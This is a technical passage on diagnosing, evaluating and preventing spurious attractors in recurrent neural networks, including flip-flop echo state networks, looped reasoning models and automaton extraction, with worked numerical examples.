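1. Find where the error begins. Calculate the error at every step and look for runs of steps above a chosen tolerance, leaving out the few steps that a correct switch takes.
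2. Find the last pulse before the error, and take the internal states just before and just after it.
3. Run the network on from both states with zero input until it settles, and identify the attractors it reaches. The state before the pulse should lead to the attractor that the task required at that time.
4. Apply the same pulse to the same starting state again, first without noise and then many times with new noise.
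5. Nudge the state after the pulse across the border of the spurious basin, and check that the error disappears. As a control, apply nudges of the same length that stay inside the basin.

If the state before the pulse already leads to a wrong attractor in step 3, the fault began earlier, and one should go back another pulse. In the flawed network with attractors A to D, for example, the output is accurate while the network is in C, but the network misses the next pulse of −1. The error appears only at that pulse, although the network was already in the wrong attractor.

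Step 5 tests whether the basin determines the outcome. The one-bit memory with b = 0.2 is small enough to test by hand. A negative pulse takes this network from (0.998, 0.998) to (−0.984, 0.998), and the target output is then −1. The table shows what happens from that state and after three nudges, each of length 0.75.

| State after the pulse | Attractor reached | Output |
|---|---|---|
| (−0.984, 0.998), no nudge | (−0.982, 0.982) | 0 |
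| (−0.984, 0.248) | (−0.998, −0.998) | −0.998 |
| (−0.234, 0.998) | (0.998, 0.998) | 0.998 |
| (−0.454, 0.468) | (−0.982, 0.982) | 0 |

Lowering y repairs the error. Raising x also moves the state out of the spurious basin, but into the old value's basin, so the network misses the switch. The diagonal nudge is just as long but leaves the state in the spurious basin, so the error remains. The outcome therefore depends on which basin the state ends up in, not on the size of the nudge.

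With 500 neurons, a nudge in a random direction is unlikely to push the state across the relevant basin boundary. It is better to find another moment in the recording when the same pulse arrived, the same output was required and the network responded correctly, then move the faulty state in a straight line towards the correct one and see where the outcome changes. Halving the interval ten times locates this point to within a thousandth of the distance between the two states. If the error disappears exactly where the state leaves the spurious basin, the diagnosis is well supported.

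Ceni and colleagues did only the first part of this work. They located the error on a plot of the output, listed the attractors and estimated the connections between them. They also mapped the basins in the plane of the fixed points by running the network from each starting point for 300 steps without input. They do not report continuing the run from the recorded states near step 13,200, replaying the pulse or nudging the state.

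The diagnosis therefore rests on a match between the faulty output and the output of a spurious attractor, and on an easy connection to that attractor. The match is fairly specific, because two numbers agree and no permitted output is close to them. However, the read-out reduces 500 values to two, so very different internal states can give the same output. The map of the basins does not resolve this ambiguity, because pulses push the state out of the plane in the flip-flop networks. The explanation is probably right, but the causal link is an inference that a few more simulations could have tested.

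### Other causes of a wrong output

A wrong output can have causes that have nothing to do with spurious attractors, and each leaves different signs.

| Cause | Output during the error | Run on with zero input | What removes the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious attractor | Constant, often at a value the task does not use | Stays at the spurious attractor | Moving the state into the right basin |
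| Slow drift or forgetting | Changes gradually and gets worse with time | Keeps moving away from the stored value | Shorter gaps between inputs |
| Noise-driven jump | Constant, at another permitted value | Stays at the wrong task attractor | Turning off the noise |
| Pulse too weak | Returns to the old value after the pulse | Settles at the old task attractor | A stronger pulse |
| Poor read-out | Constant, with the same offset on every visit | Stays at the right task attractor | A better read-out of the same states |

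Noise is an unlikely trigger in the central case. During training, each neuron received noise with a standard deviation of 10⁻⁴, which adds up to a push of about 0.002 per step across 500 neurons. The grid around each attractor covered pushes of up to 9 along each axis, since it had to include the states that pulses produced. Ceni and colleagues raised the noise in tests of two other flip-flop networks, and the less robust one broke down only at a standard deviation of 0.08. They attribute such failures to unnecessary switches between attractors whose basins lie close together.

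A pulse that is too weak is easier to identify, because the output returns to its old value. The one-bit memory with b = 0.6 fails this way after a single negative pulse. Ceni and colleagues found that their two-neuron network for two bits needs a stronger pulse when the target basin is narrow. An input weight of 6 was enough for every coupling they considered.

In an echo state network with output feedback, a poor read-out is harder to tell apart from a spurious attractor. Retraining the output weights also changes the attractors, so an error that disappears afterwards may have had either cause. To separate the two, one can fit a second read-out to the recorded states without feeding its output back into the network. If this read-out gives the right answer during the error, the network still holds the information. A surrogate state would also pass this test, so one has to check the list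 of attractors as well.

Forgetting is the easiest cause to confuse with a spurious attractor. Ghazizadeh and Ching (2021), in *Slow manifolds within network dynamics encode working memory efficiently and robustly*, trained 1,524 recurrent networks on a memory task. Each network received two noisy signals derived from handwritten digits, with a delay after each, and had to give the sum at the end. To find out how a network held the first stimulus, they stopped the trial at the end of the first delay and let the network run without input for ten times the length of a trial.

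In 703 networks, the state stayed at a fixed point that represented the stimulus. In 534 others, it moved away and always ended at the same fixed point, whichever stimulus the network had received. These networks held the memory in a slow movement towards that point. In another 182, the state approached a repeating cycle, and the remaining 105 networks behaved differently depending on the stimulus.

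Step 3 of the procedure can mislead in the 534 networks. If run for long enough, such a network reaches an attractor that represents nothing in the task, after correct trials as well as after errors, so reaching it after an error doesn't show that it caused the error. One should therefore run the same test from correct stretches of the recording, and check that the network was already close to the suspected attractor when the error occurred. The attractor in these networks is spurious by the definition used here, but it does no harm during a normal trial, and the slow region around it holds the memory.

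Lengthening the delay distinguishes an error caused by a stable state from one caused by gradual memory loss. When Ghazizadeh and Ching extended the delay to five times its normal length, the networks with a fixed point for each memory performed as before. The others worked at delays up to twice the normal length, but gradually lost the stimulus at longer ones. An error caused by a stable state depends much less on the delay, because the output stays at the same wrong value however long the delay lasts.

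Ghazizadeh and Ching also added noise to the first stimulus. The networks that stored memories at fixed points failed after modest noise, while the forgetful networks tolerated noise stronger than the stimulus. Plots of the states suggested that the noise had pushed the first group into the basin of the wrong memory. Removing spurious attractors would not prevent this kind of error, because the network settles at a task attractor and gives an ordinary output that is wrong only for that trial.

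### Different inputs that lead to the same state

An attractor can also cause errors when too many input histories lead to it. In *Spatiotemporal discrimination in attractor networks with short-term synaptic plasticity*, Ballintyn, Shlaer and Miller (2019) simulated randomly connected networks of 100 excitatory units and one inhibitory unit. The networks had no long-term learning, but their connections weakened temporarily with use. Strong self-excitation let each excitatory unit stay on or off after a stimulus ended, so a network had many stable states.

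In one task, the input was a sequence of six stimuli, each "left" or "right", which gives 64 possible sequences. Ballintyn and colleagues presented each sequence ten times and recorded the average final state. They then presented each sequence ten more times and checked which of the 64 averages each new final state was closest to. Some networks identified every sequence, while another scored 0.338 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

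A network confuses two stimulus histories when they leave it in different states but the next stimulus takes both states to the same final state. From then on, it responds to both histories in the same way. In a well-performing network, two sequences that differed in a single stimulus first led to separate attractors, but the distance between the states shrank slowly with each further stimulus the sequences shared.

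To see which mistakes this causes, Ballintyn and colleagues trained a simple read-out to decide whether a sequence contained more left or more right stimuli. They looked at networks that were correct more than 73% of the time, which is the score from using only the last stimulus, since it matches the majority in 32 of the 44 sequences that have one. Even these networks made more errors when the first or last stimulus differed from the majority.

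Doubling the gap between stimuli from 1.5 to 3 seconds did not harm performance, which rules out forgetting as the main cause. Randomly varying the strength of the stimuli, with a standard deviation of 10%, severely reduced the networks' ability to tell sequences apart. Small differences in a pulse can change which basin the state lands in, so the same sequence may lead to different attractors.

These errors fit the general account, in which inputs move a network between stable states and some of the moves cause wrong answers, but not the narrower account of a spurious attractor. Nobody had assigned meanings to the states of these random networks in advance, so none of the states is surplus. The errors occur because one state stands for several input histories that require different answers. Detecting this requires comparing the states reached after different inputs, because tracing a single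 error would lead to a normal attractor.

### Networks trained to make errors

In *Setting Up for Failure* (2025), Radmard, Bays and Lengyel trained recurrent networks to make the same mistakes as people. Their task presents two coloured items at different locations. After a delay, a cue indicates one location, and after another delay the network has to report the colour shown there. People sometimes report the colour of the other item instead, which psychologists call a swap error.

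Human experiments produce too little data to train a network, so Radmard and colleagues generated artificial responses from a statistical model of human errors. They adapted a training method from diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise step by step. This allowed a network to learn a distribution with two peaks, one at each colour. The networks reproduced the intended rates of swap errors fairly well, including a higher rate when the two items were close together.

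Networks trained only to be accurate made no swap errors, even when Radmard and colleagues used more noise or placed the items closer together than in training. A network trained to make swap errors answered correctly once they removed its noise. Noise therefore seems to determine which of two answers these networks give, after training has made both possible.

The wrong colour was part of the swap-error networks' training target, whereas the flip-flop network's targets never included its unintended state, (−0.84, −0.40). Radmard and colleagues leave a trial-by-trial analysis of the dynamics to future work, so their study does not show whether a swap error is a jump into another basin.

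Recordings from monkeys suggest another possible cause, in which the memory is correct but the animal uses the wrong part of it. In *The neural basis of swap errors in working memory* (2024), Alleman, Panichello and colleagues analysed the activity of 80 to 181 recording units at a time while two monkeys performed a similar task. They compared the activity on trials that ended in a swap error with the activity they predicted if the animal had paired the colours with the wrong locations.

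Alleman and colleagues found no strong evidence of wrong pairings before the cue. After the cue, the activity on swap trials usually resembled one of two error patterns, with an estimated probability of 0.67 to 0.79 in one monkey and 0.74 to 0.88 in the other. They conclude that swap errors mainly arise when the animal selects the wrong item from a correct memory. In an artificial network, one could identify this cause by checking that a separate read-out can still decode both items correctly just before the cue. The flip-flop task doesn't require selecting an item from memory, but many tasks with several stored items do.

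### Wrong fixed points in reasoning models

Some recent reasoning models are also recurrent, and their errors can be traced in a similar way. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) receives a puzzle, such as a sudoku, and repeatedly applies the same block of computation to an internal state:

z[i+1] = F(z[i], x)

Here x is the puzzle, which stays the same throughout, and each application of F is one segment. After up to 16 segments, a read-out converts the state into a completed grid. Ideally, the state that gives the solution is a stable fixed point, so further segments do not change the answer.

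Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, plotted the paths of the model's internal state on difficult sudokus and found four patterns. In some runs the model found the solution within a few segments. In others it stayed near a wrong answer for a while, then suddenly jumped to the solution. Some failed runs wandered or oscillated without settling, and others converged to a fixed point that gave a wrong answer.

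They also tested how the starting state affects the result, as Ceni and colleagues did by mapping the basins of the faulty flip-flop network. For one puzzle, they started the model from many points in a plane containing both a correct and a misleading fixed point. The model solved the puzzle in one or two segments when it started closer to the correct point, but when it started closer to the misleading one, it stayed there for many segments or permanently. A clear line separated the two regions, much like the border between two basins.

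However, the misleading point in this puzzle cannot be a true attractor. Ren and Liu took the puzzle from the runs that lingered at a wrong answer before reaching the solution. Because the model has no noise and its input is constant, its state could not have left a true attractor, so the point must be a saddle or a slow point. Only runs that never leave the wrong answer can involve a spurious attractor, and 16 segments may be too few to tell which runs those are.

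To explain why the model gets stuck at misleading points, Ren and Liu counted conflicts, which occur when a digit appears more than once in a row, column or box. A correct sudoku has none. Along the line from the misleading point to the solution, the number of conflicts rose slightly before falling to zero, so a process that only reduced conflicts would get stuck at the misleading point. They caution that this does not show that the model minimises conflicts.

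The model also had the opposite problem, where the required state was unstable. On very easy sudokus, with only one row or even one cell missing, it sometimes found the solution and then changed it. It kept the correct answer only about 75% of the time. Ren and Liu blame the training data, which contained very hard puzzles but hardly any that were nearly solved. Adding partly solved copies of the training puzzles removed this fault and raised accuracy on the difficult test set, Sudoku-Extreme, from 55.0% to 59.9%.

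They then gave the model more chances to avoid a misleading point. Relabelling the digits produces an equivalent puzzle that the model treats as new, and the model follows different paths on the same puzzle when it uses weights saved at different times during training. Accuracy rose from 55.0% to 73.2% with a majority vote over nine relabelled versions, or to 64.2% with a vote over ten sets of weights instead. Combining all three methods raised it to 96.9%.

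This improvement is weaker evidence for misleading fixed points than it may seem, because a vote over varied attempts can correct many kinds of error. In the same study, the main cause of failure on a set of difficult mazes was that the model did not keep its correct answer, and misleading fixed points were rarer. The same approach still raised accuracy on those mazes from 74.5% to 93.3%. Ren and Liu do not count how many failures ended at a wrong fixed point in either task, so the share of errors caused by such points is unknown.

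Spurious attractors may also occur in looped language models, which pass text through the same layers several times. *Solve the Loop* (2026) cites an analysis in which the internal state converged to a fixed point for the vast majority of tokens (words or word fragments). According to *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026), the state often follows a stable cycle through the layers, with each layer returning to its own fixed point on every pass. Because the state still changes from layer to layer, a search for fixed points should compare states after complete passes.

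Convergence also needs a strict definition. For the looped model Huginn, *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) counts a token as converged once its state changes by less than 2% per pass for the rest of the observed run. This criterion is useful for measuring when a token settles, but a slow point can also meet it. The single neuron near its fold at w = 0.906 moves by only about 0.06% per step at its slowest, although it has no fixed point there.

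Even a run that truly converges can give a wrong answer. *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (2026) therefore counts a run as successful only if it reaches a correct fixed point, and requires the fixed points to change with the input. Tracing an error in a looped transformer to a spurious attractor would require starting the model from several internal states on the same input, finding at least two stable results, and showing that only one of them gives the wrong answer.

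## Evaluating a recurrent network beyond mean-squared error

Mean-squared error averages the errors over a whole test, so evaluating a network for spurious attractors requires other measures that distinguish a few serious errors from many small ones.

### What the average hides

The faulty flip-flop network in the previous section gave (−0.84, −0.40) when the target was (−1, −1). The two outputs were off by 0.16 and 0.60, so the squared errors are 0.026 and 0.36, and the mean-squared error is 0.193.

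Suppose a network spends 10 of every 1,000 steps in this state and is otherwise perfect. Its MSE is 0.193 × 0.01, or 0.0019. Another network has no spurious attractor, but both of its outputs are off by 0.044 at every step. Its MSE is 0.044², which is also 0.0019, so MSE can't distinguish the two networks, though other simple measures can.

| Measure | Network with a spurious attractor | Network with a small constant error |
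|---|---|---|
| MSE | 0.0019 | 0.0019 |
| Largest error in one output | 0.60 | 0.044 |
| Share of steps with an error above 0.25 | 1% | 0% |
| Longest run of such steps | 10 | 0 |

The constant error makes the output less precise, which is harmless for most purposes, but the spurious attractor will cause the same fault whenever the same conditions recur.

A network can have a low mean-squared error (MSE) even if its output is sometimes completely wrong. If one of two outputs is −1 when it should be 1, the squared error averaged over both is 2. A missed switch that causes this error for 20 steps adds only 0.0004 to the MSE of a 100,000-step test, so a network could miss two such switches and still have an MSE below 10⁻³.

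The MSE limits how often a fault can occur. Suppose that one kind of pulse, such as (−1, 0), always moved the network from (−1, −1) to the spurious state, and that any next pulse moved it out again. At the pulse rates in the flip-flop task, the network would spend 5% of its time in the spurious state, which would add about 0.01 to the MSE. The same fault at the mirror-image state would double this increase. Ceni and colleagues report an MSE of the order of 10⁻³. If that figure describes the network running on its own outputs, the fault followed only some pulses of any one kind, perhaps those that arrived before the network had settled.

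An echo state network with output feedback can have a very low MSE during training, when the feedback line carries the correct output, even if the finished network has spurious attractors. Only a test with the network's own output on the feedback line can reveal these attractors.

### Equal accuracy, unequal noise tolerance

Ceni and colleagues also asked whether networks with the same training error are equally robust. They selected two echo state networks that both solved the two-bit flip-flop with a training MSE of about 10⁻⁴ and ran them on the same 100,000 input steps. During the test, they added random noise to the summed input of every neuron and raised its standard deviation in eight steps, from 0.0001 to 0.16.

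One network broke down at a noise standard deviation of 0.08 and the other at 0.14. The next lower levels tested were 0.05 and 0.12, so the more robust network tolerated between 1.5 and 2.8 times as much noise.

The two networks' graphs of attractors and excitable connections also differed. The less robust network had two unwanted connections, and the effective excitabilities of its wanted connections were unbalanced, especially those leaving (1, 1) and (−1, −1). The more robust network had balanced connections and no unwanted ones detectable at the grid's resolution.

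Ceni and colleagues attribute the difference to the basins of attraction, since noise causes more unnecessary switches when a neighbouring basin begins close to the attractor or is much larger than the others.

This comparison of two networks shows that equal training errors do not guarantee equal robustness, but it does not establish what makes a network robust. The less robust network had both unwanted connections and unbalanced ones, so either could be the cause. A measure unrelated to robustness would also rank two networks correctly half the time. Ceni and colleagues give no numerical criterion for a breakdown, and they mention no spurious attractors when describing this experiment, so the experiment is evidence about unwanted connections in general.

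A stronger test would be to train perhaps 50 networks to a similar MSE, compute the effective excitabilities first, and then check how well they predict the noise level at which each network fails. It should include a simpler predictor for comparison, such as the smallest excitability threshold in each network.

### An evaluation in order of cost

The table lists seven tests for a flip-flop network, roughly in order of increasing effort. The sequence is a proposal based on the studies discussed so far, not an established standard.

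| Test | What it catches | What it misses | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error for each kind of transition | Faults tied to one state and one input | Faults that need a rare sequence of inputs | All 20 cases are within tolerance, with enough examples of each |
| Longest run of wrong outputs | A network that is stuck until the next input | Frequent short errors, and wrong internal states with correct outputs | No run is longer than a correct switch takes |
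| Long gaps and rare sequences | Drift, forgetting and mistakes after closely spaced pulses | Sequences that nobody thought to include | Accuracy is as good as in the ordinary test |
| Random starting states | Attractors that the ordinary test never entered | Attractors with small basins | Every run gives the right output once both channels have received a pulse |
| Labelled list of attractors | Missing states, surplus states and states that respond wrongly to later inputs | Cycles, and any attractor the search did not find | Every required state is present, and every extra one has a label |
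| Reachability of each spurious attractor | Inputs that lead to it, and inputs that come close | Routes through unsettled states, if all tests start from rest | No input leads to it, and the margin exceeds the expected noise |
| Noise tolerance | Narrow basins and low thresholds | Faults that occur without noise, and other kinds of noise | The network fails only well above the noise expected in use |

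**Transitions.** With a pulse probability of 0.1, a test of 100,000 steps contains about 10,000 pulses. There are four correct outputs and four kinds of pulse, so each of the 16 combinations occurs about 625 times. In eight of these combinations, the pulse should leave the output unchanged. A test that scores only the switches would ignore these cases, although the error in the central study may have followed such a pulse.

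A test with no failures is stronger evidence of reliability when it includes more examples. If an event does not occur in n independent trials, its true rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. With no failures in 625 examples, a transition could still fail up to about 0.5% of the time.

The length of the longest run of errors depends on the tolerance, which one should choose based on the intended use before looking at the results. In a 100,000-step test, the longest gap between pulses is typically about 90 steps, so a network that is stuck until the next pulse could be wrong for that long.

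Random test sequences contain few extreme cases. The chance that a gap between pulses lasts at least 200 steps is 0.9²⁰⁰, or less than one in a billion, so the ordinary test does not measure whether memories fade over several hundred steps. Any particular series of three pulses on consecutive steps occurs about 1.6 times in 100,000 steps.

Such cases are easy to test systematically. There are 64 possible series of three pulses. Starting each from all four task attractors, with every combination of spacings from one to five steps, takes 6,400 runs of 50 steps each, or 320,000 steps in total.

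Once both channels have received a pulse, which takes 30 steps on average, the correct output no longer depends on the network's starting state. Any wrong output after that indicates a fault. If 1% of starting states lead to a particular attractor, 300 random starts have a 95% chance of including at least one of those states.

The fault may not matter in practice. The small network with attractors A to D would fail this test, although no pulse can take it from A or B to the faulty C. A failure from a random state therefore doesn't prove that the network will make errors, but it is a reason to test whether inputs can drive the network to the faulty attractor.

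Tests of attractors, reachability and noise tolerance need access to the internal state or control over the noise, and they take more computation. A grid with 12 points per edge in three dimensions has 1,728 starting states. Running each for 300 steps takes about 520,000 steps per attractor, or 3.1 million for a network with six attractors. Testing eight noise levels ten times each on a 100,000-step sequence takes 8 million steps. Evaluators should define failure under noise in advance, for example as the first wrong transition, because the MSE can stay low after individual transitions have started to fail.

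### Finding failures with an extracted automaton

Any fixed set of test sequences may miss one that causes output errors. Automaton extraction uses the network's internal states to look for such sequences. An automaton here is a finite-state machine that reads a string of symbols and accepts or rejects it. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) presents an influential version of the method.

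Their method builds on L*, an algorithm that learns an automaton by asking two kinds of question. One is whether a given string should be accepted, which the trained network can answer directly. The other is whether a proposed automaton is equivalent to the network, and if not, for which string they differ. This is probably intractable to answer exactly, so Weiss and colleagues approximate it:

1. Divide the network's state space into regions, starting with a single region, and treat each region as one state of a second automaton.
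2. Explore this second automaton alongside the one that L* proposes, and look for a string on which they disagree.
3. Run that string through the network. If the proposed automaton was wrong, return the string to L* as a counterexample. If the regions were too coarse, split one of them and start the comparison again.

Every counterexample comes from an actual run of the network, so it accurately shows how the network behaves on that input. One still has to check the network's answer against the task, because L* may have proposed the wrong automaton while the network was right.

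Weiss and colleagues trained an LSTM to recognise simple email addresses. It classified all 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings correctly. The method took less than four seconds each to find that the network also accepted "25.net", "5x.nem" and "2hs.net", none of which contains an @ sign. Random sampling found no new counterexamples in 400 seconds.

A network trained to check whether parentheses were balanced had a similar fault. It classified all of its roughly 44,600 training strings correctly but accepted an unbalanced string that the extraction found. Weiss and colleagues also cite an earlier text-conversion network that made no errors on 2.2 million validation examples but made a few on 240,000 new ones.

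The method works best when the network has learned something simple. For seven small standard languages, it recovered the correct automaton from each network in under two seconds. With randomly generated languages, it reached the exact target in 36 of 54 experiments. For the faulty email network, it ran out of time after producing a 134-state automaton whose accuracy on the training set was close to chance. Even when the method finishes, it does not guarantee that the automaton is equivalent to the network, and in one experiment it accepted a two-state automaton that matched the network poorly.

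In the email experiment, Weiss and colleagues looked for strings that produce wrong answers, not for stable states, so the experiment does not show that spurious attractors caused the errors. But their approach would suit a search for harmful attractors, because L* always builds the smallest automaton that fits its data. It merges attractors that behave identically into one state and omits any that no input can reach.

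The flip-flop would need a version of the algorithm that handles several output values. An automaton that records only the signs of the outputs would probably merge the surrogate state (−0.84, −0.40) with (−1, −1). To reveal the inaccurate state, the automaton would have to treat outputs outside the tolerance as a separate value.

### Long-run behaviour and unseen basins

Researchers in dynamical systems reconstruction train models to reproduce an unknown system from recordings of it, so they also have to decide whether a model with accurate predictions has the right attractors. In *Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, Göring, Hess and colleagues (2024) give three reasons not to judge such models by the MSE. In a chaotic system, tiny differences grow so fast that even a perfect model soon has a large error. The MSE also doesn't measure long-term properties, and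 it may not reflect that a system has several attractors. The flip-flop task isn't chaotic, but the other two objections apply to it.

Göring and colleagues propose two measures of error for comparing the model with the true system from many starting states. The statistical error is the difference in how much time the two spend in each part of the state space over a long run. The topological error is the share of starting states from which the model ends up in the wrong kind of long-term behaviour or in the wrong place. They prove that if a model lacks one of the true attractors, both errors are proportional to the volume of that attractor's basin.

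The topological error also detects extra attractors. If 2% of the starting states lead to a spurious attractor far from the correct one, the error is at least 0.02. But this measure weights all starting states equally, even those the network never visits. A large basin that no input reaches therefore raises the error a lot, while a tiny basin where one kind of pulse always lands hardly affects it. The measure would complement a reachability test but could not replace one.

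Göring and colleagues found that a good fit in one basin is little evidence of a good fit in another. They used the Duffing system, an oscillator that has two stable states in their setting, and trained three leading kinds of model on four trajectories from one basin. In 50 independent trainings of each kind, the models generally failed to reproduce the unseen basin. They then took 20 models that reproduced both basins and retrained each one 20 times on data from only one basin. The error in the other basin rose about twentyfold, but the error in the training basin stayed largely the same, so a test confined to the training basin would have missed the failure.

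Recent studies in this field commonly use the state-space divergence. One divides the state space into bins, or fits a smooth distribution when there are too many dimensions, and compares how often the data and the model visit each part. In its usual form, the divergence is

D = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of time that the data spend in bin i, and qᵢ is the model's share. *Parallel-in-Time Training of Recurrent Neural Networks for Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* (2026) runs models for three times the length of the data, so that a model whose behaviour is only right for a while does not get a good score. The same precaution makes sense for a memory network, where a slow point can look like an attractor in a short test.

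This formula penalises missing states much more than extra ones. Suppose a model spends 1% of its time at a spurious attractor and otherwise visits each bin in the same proportions as the data. Then D is ln(1/0.99), or about 0.01. If the model instead never visits a bin that contains 1% of the data, qᵢ is zero and D is infinite, though in practice smoothing makes it large but finite. Computing the divergence in both directions would make the extra attractor easier to see.

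The choice of starting states also matters. *Continual Learning of Dynamical Systems in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) discards the start of each run and uses five starting points along the test trajectory. Five may be enough for a system with one attractor, but they can easily miss a spurious attractor.

Long-run statistics also don't measure whether a memory network gives the right output at the right time. *Cell-type-specific modularity in E/I networks shapes dynamical regimes and computational capabilities* (2026) scores echo state networks both by how long their predictions stay accurate and by how well the distribution of their values matches the data. It notes that a network can match the distribution well even though its individual predictions soon fail. For example, a flip-flop network that didn't respond to its inputs and spent a quarter of its time at each of the four valid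 output values would match the distribution perfectly, but each of its two outputs would be wrong half the time. One should therefore compare distributions separately for each required memory state.

### Comparing a network with a known solution

Another approach is to compare a trained network's internal dynamics with those of a reference system. In *Recurrent Neural Network Learning of Performance and Intrinsic Population Dynamics*, Salatiello and Giese (2020) trained networks to reproduce the muscle signals of a simulated motor cortex. Networks that learned only these outputs made larger errors on new reach directions than networks that also learned the activity of some of the simulated neurons. This suggests that internal dynamics can affect performance outside the training data, though the networks that learned neural activity also received more information during training.

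Dynamical similarity analysis measures how much the dynamics of two systems differ as a single distance. It expands recordings from both systems into a higher-dimensional space, for instance by adding past values to each state, and fits a linear update to each system's expanded data. It then rotates one of the fitted matrices to match the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining difference. In one version, the distance ranges from 0 (most similar) to π/2.

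For a two-bit flip-flop, the hand-built network of two neurons could serve as the reference. However, there is no natural threshold for an acceptable distance, and a spurious attractor that occupies 1% of a recording would probably have little effect on the fitted matrix. *Dynamical similarity analysis can identify compositional dynamics developing in RNNs* (2024) argues for checking similarity measures on test cases where the link between activity and computation is known. A suitable test case here would be two networks that are identical except that one has a reachable spurious attractor.

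The most developed set of such test cases is the *Computation-through-Dynamics Toolkit* (2026), which began as a preprint by Versteeg, McCart and colleagues (2025) called the *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark*. The toolkit is meant for models that infer a brain circuit's dynamics from recorded activity. It provides networks trained on known tasks, including a three-bit flip-flop, and simulates neural recordings from them. Researchers can then fit a model to the recordings and check whether it recovers the original network's dynamics.

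Versteeg and colleagues use the term "invented feature" for anything in the fitted model that the original network lacks, such as an extra fixed point. This is similar to a spurious attractor, except that a spurious attractor is absent from the task rather than from the original network. If the original network had a spurious attractor, an accurate model should reproduce it.

One experiment examined how models acquire features that the original network lacks. It used 35 models fitted to the flip-flop recordings, five at each of seven sizes from 2 to 64 state variables. The smallest models reproduced the neural activity poorly. Larger models reproduced it well, but as their size increased, more of their internal activity had no counterpart in the original network. Comparing the distributions of observed and predicted activity mostly showed how accurately a model reproduced the recordings and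 did not detect the invented features. The models with 8 to 16 state variables best matched the original network's largest Lyapunov exponent, which measures how fast nearby states separate or converge.

In another experiment, the models had to infer the inputs as well as the dynamics. Some produced activity almost identical to the original network's but had none of its relevant fixed points. Their inferred inputs resembled the network's state, so the memory was stored in the part of the model that supplied the inputs rather than in its dynamics. Only models with accurate inputs had stable points at the corners of the cube and unstable ones along its edges. Closely matching activity is therefore weak evidence about a model's attractors, as is a low MSE.

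Versteeg and colleagues avoid a single overall score because researchers may optimise the score rather than the property it should measure. They acknowledge that their metrics use a model's activity and firing rates, not its update rule. These metrics can't detect an attractor that the model never approaches in the test data, so the toolkit also includes a fixed-point search.

### When behavioural tests are enough

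A user may reasonably object that only the outputs matter. Unreachable attractors and exact copies of task attractors cause no output errors, so rejecting networks based on their number of attractors would discard many that work well.

Behavioural tests can also take less work than analysing the attractors. In the central study, a plot of the output showed the error before anyone had done that analysis, and a test for the longest run of wrong outputs would have found it automatically. A network of 500 neurons runs fast enough to test for rare failures by brute force. It takes about 3 million pulses without a failure, or 30 million steps, to show with 95% confidence that fewer than one pulse in a million causes an error.

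A search for attractors may also miss some, so finding no spurious ones is no more of a guarantee than finding no errors in a behavioural test, and it gives less information about how often errors occur in use.

These are good reasons to begin with behaviour, and that may be enough for a small network with a known range of inputs. But the error rate from a behavioural test applies only to inputs like those tested. If the pulses become weaker or their timing changes, the rate may change too, and one would have to repeat the test. The excitability thresholds indicate in advance which transitions have little margin. Knowing the attractor behind an error also helps in choosing a repair, since the same wrong output could come from a poor read-out or from a state that should not exist.

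The email network is a reason to combine the two approaches. Random behavioural tests missed its errors, but a method that used its internal states to choose test strings found them. Even an incomplete list of attractors could be used in the same way, by searching for input sequences that lead to each suspicious state. If such a sequence exists, it produces a behavioural failure that anyone can reproduce without knowing how the search found it.

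## Training methods that prevent or remove spurious attractors

A training method can deal with a spurious attractor by preventing or removing it, keeping inputs from driving the network into it, or making the network give the right output there. The one-bit memory with b = 0.2 allows all three. A larger b removes the attractor, but the network then misses a switch. Sending each pulse to both neurons keeps the network from reaching the attractor. Reading the output from x alone, instead of averaging both neurons, changes the output there from 0 to −0.98, close to the target of −1.

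The last repair is harder in an echo state network with output feedback, because changing W_o also changes the attractors. One can leave W_o in the feedback loop and fit a separate read-out for the user. In the faulty network of the central study, this read-out would have to give the right values at three attractors, and the other three would follow by symmetry. A linear read-out can do this exactly if the three states are linearly independent. If they are nearly dependent, it needs large weights, which also amplify noise.

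### Stronger ridge regularisation

Ridge regression penalises large output weights. If the rows of X are the recorded states and y holds the targets, Ceni and colleagues compute

W_o = ((XᵀX + λ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy)ᵀ

Let s be the sum of the squared recorded values along a principal direction of X. The penalty multiplies the weight in that direction by s/(s + λ²). With λ² = 1, a direction with s = 10,000 keeps 99.99% of its weight, while one with s = 0.01 keeps about 1%. A moderate penalty therefore shrinks weights mainly where the recording has little data, which is where large weights can create extra fixed points unnoticed.

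The earlier example with the output G(z) = a tanh(z) + b tanh(5z) shows how a ridge penalty can both help and harm. Two pairs of weights fitted the targets 1 and −1 perfectly, but one pair also made an output of 0 stable. With even a tiny ridge penalty, training selects the other pair, because its weights are smaller. The table shows what happens as the penalty grows. In the table, r is λ² divided by the number of recorded steps.

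| r | a | b | Stable outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 0.482 | 0.633 | −1 and 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.453 | 0.595 | −0.93 and 0.93 |
| 1 | 0.295 | 0.388 | −0.53 and 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.116 | 0.152 | 0 |

The required outputs become inaccurate first. At r ≈ 4.2, the slope of G at zero falls to 1, and both required states merge with the state at zero. Beyond this point the network has a single attractor, which represents neither value. Too much regularisation can therefore destroy the memory and leave only a spurious state.

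The evidence that ridge regularisation prevents or removes spurious attractors is weak. Ceni and colleagues remark that too small a λ gives many attractors, but they provide no data, and the example above has only two neurons. The penalty limits the size of the weights, not the number of attractors. It also cannot remove the mirror images of attractors that a tanh network without bias terms always has.

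Training with several values of the penalty λ takes little computation. The feedback line carries the correct output during training, so the recorded states do not depend on W_o, and the same recording can be used for every λ. Each λ then requires solving one linear system with 500 unknowns per output. Checking the resulting networks takes more computation, because each requires its own attractor search and a test with its own output on the feedback line. A suitable λ keeps all four task attractors accurate and leaves no spurious attractor that the inputs can drive the network into.

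### Noise during training

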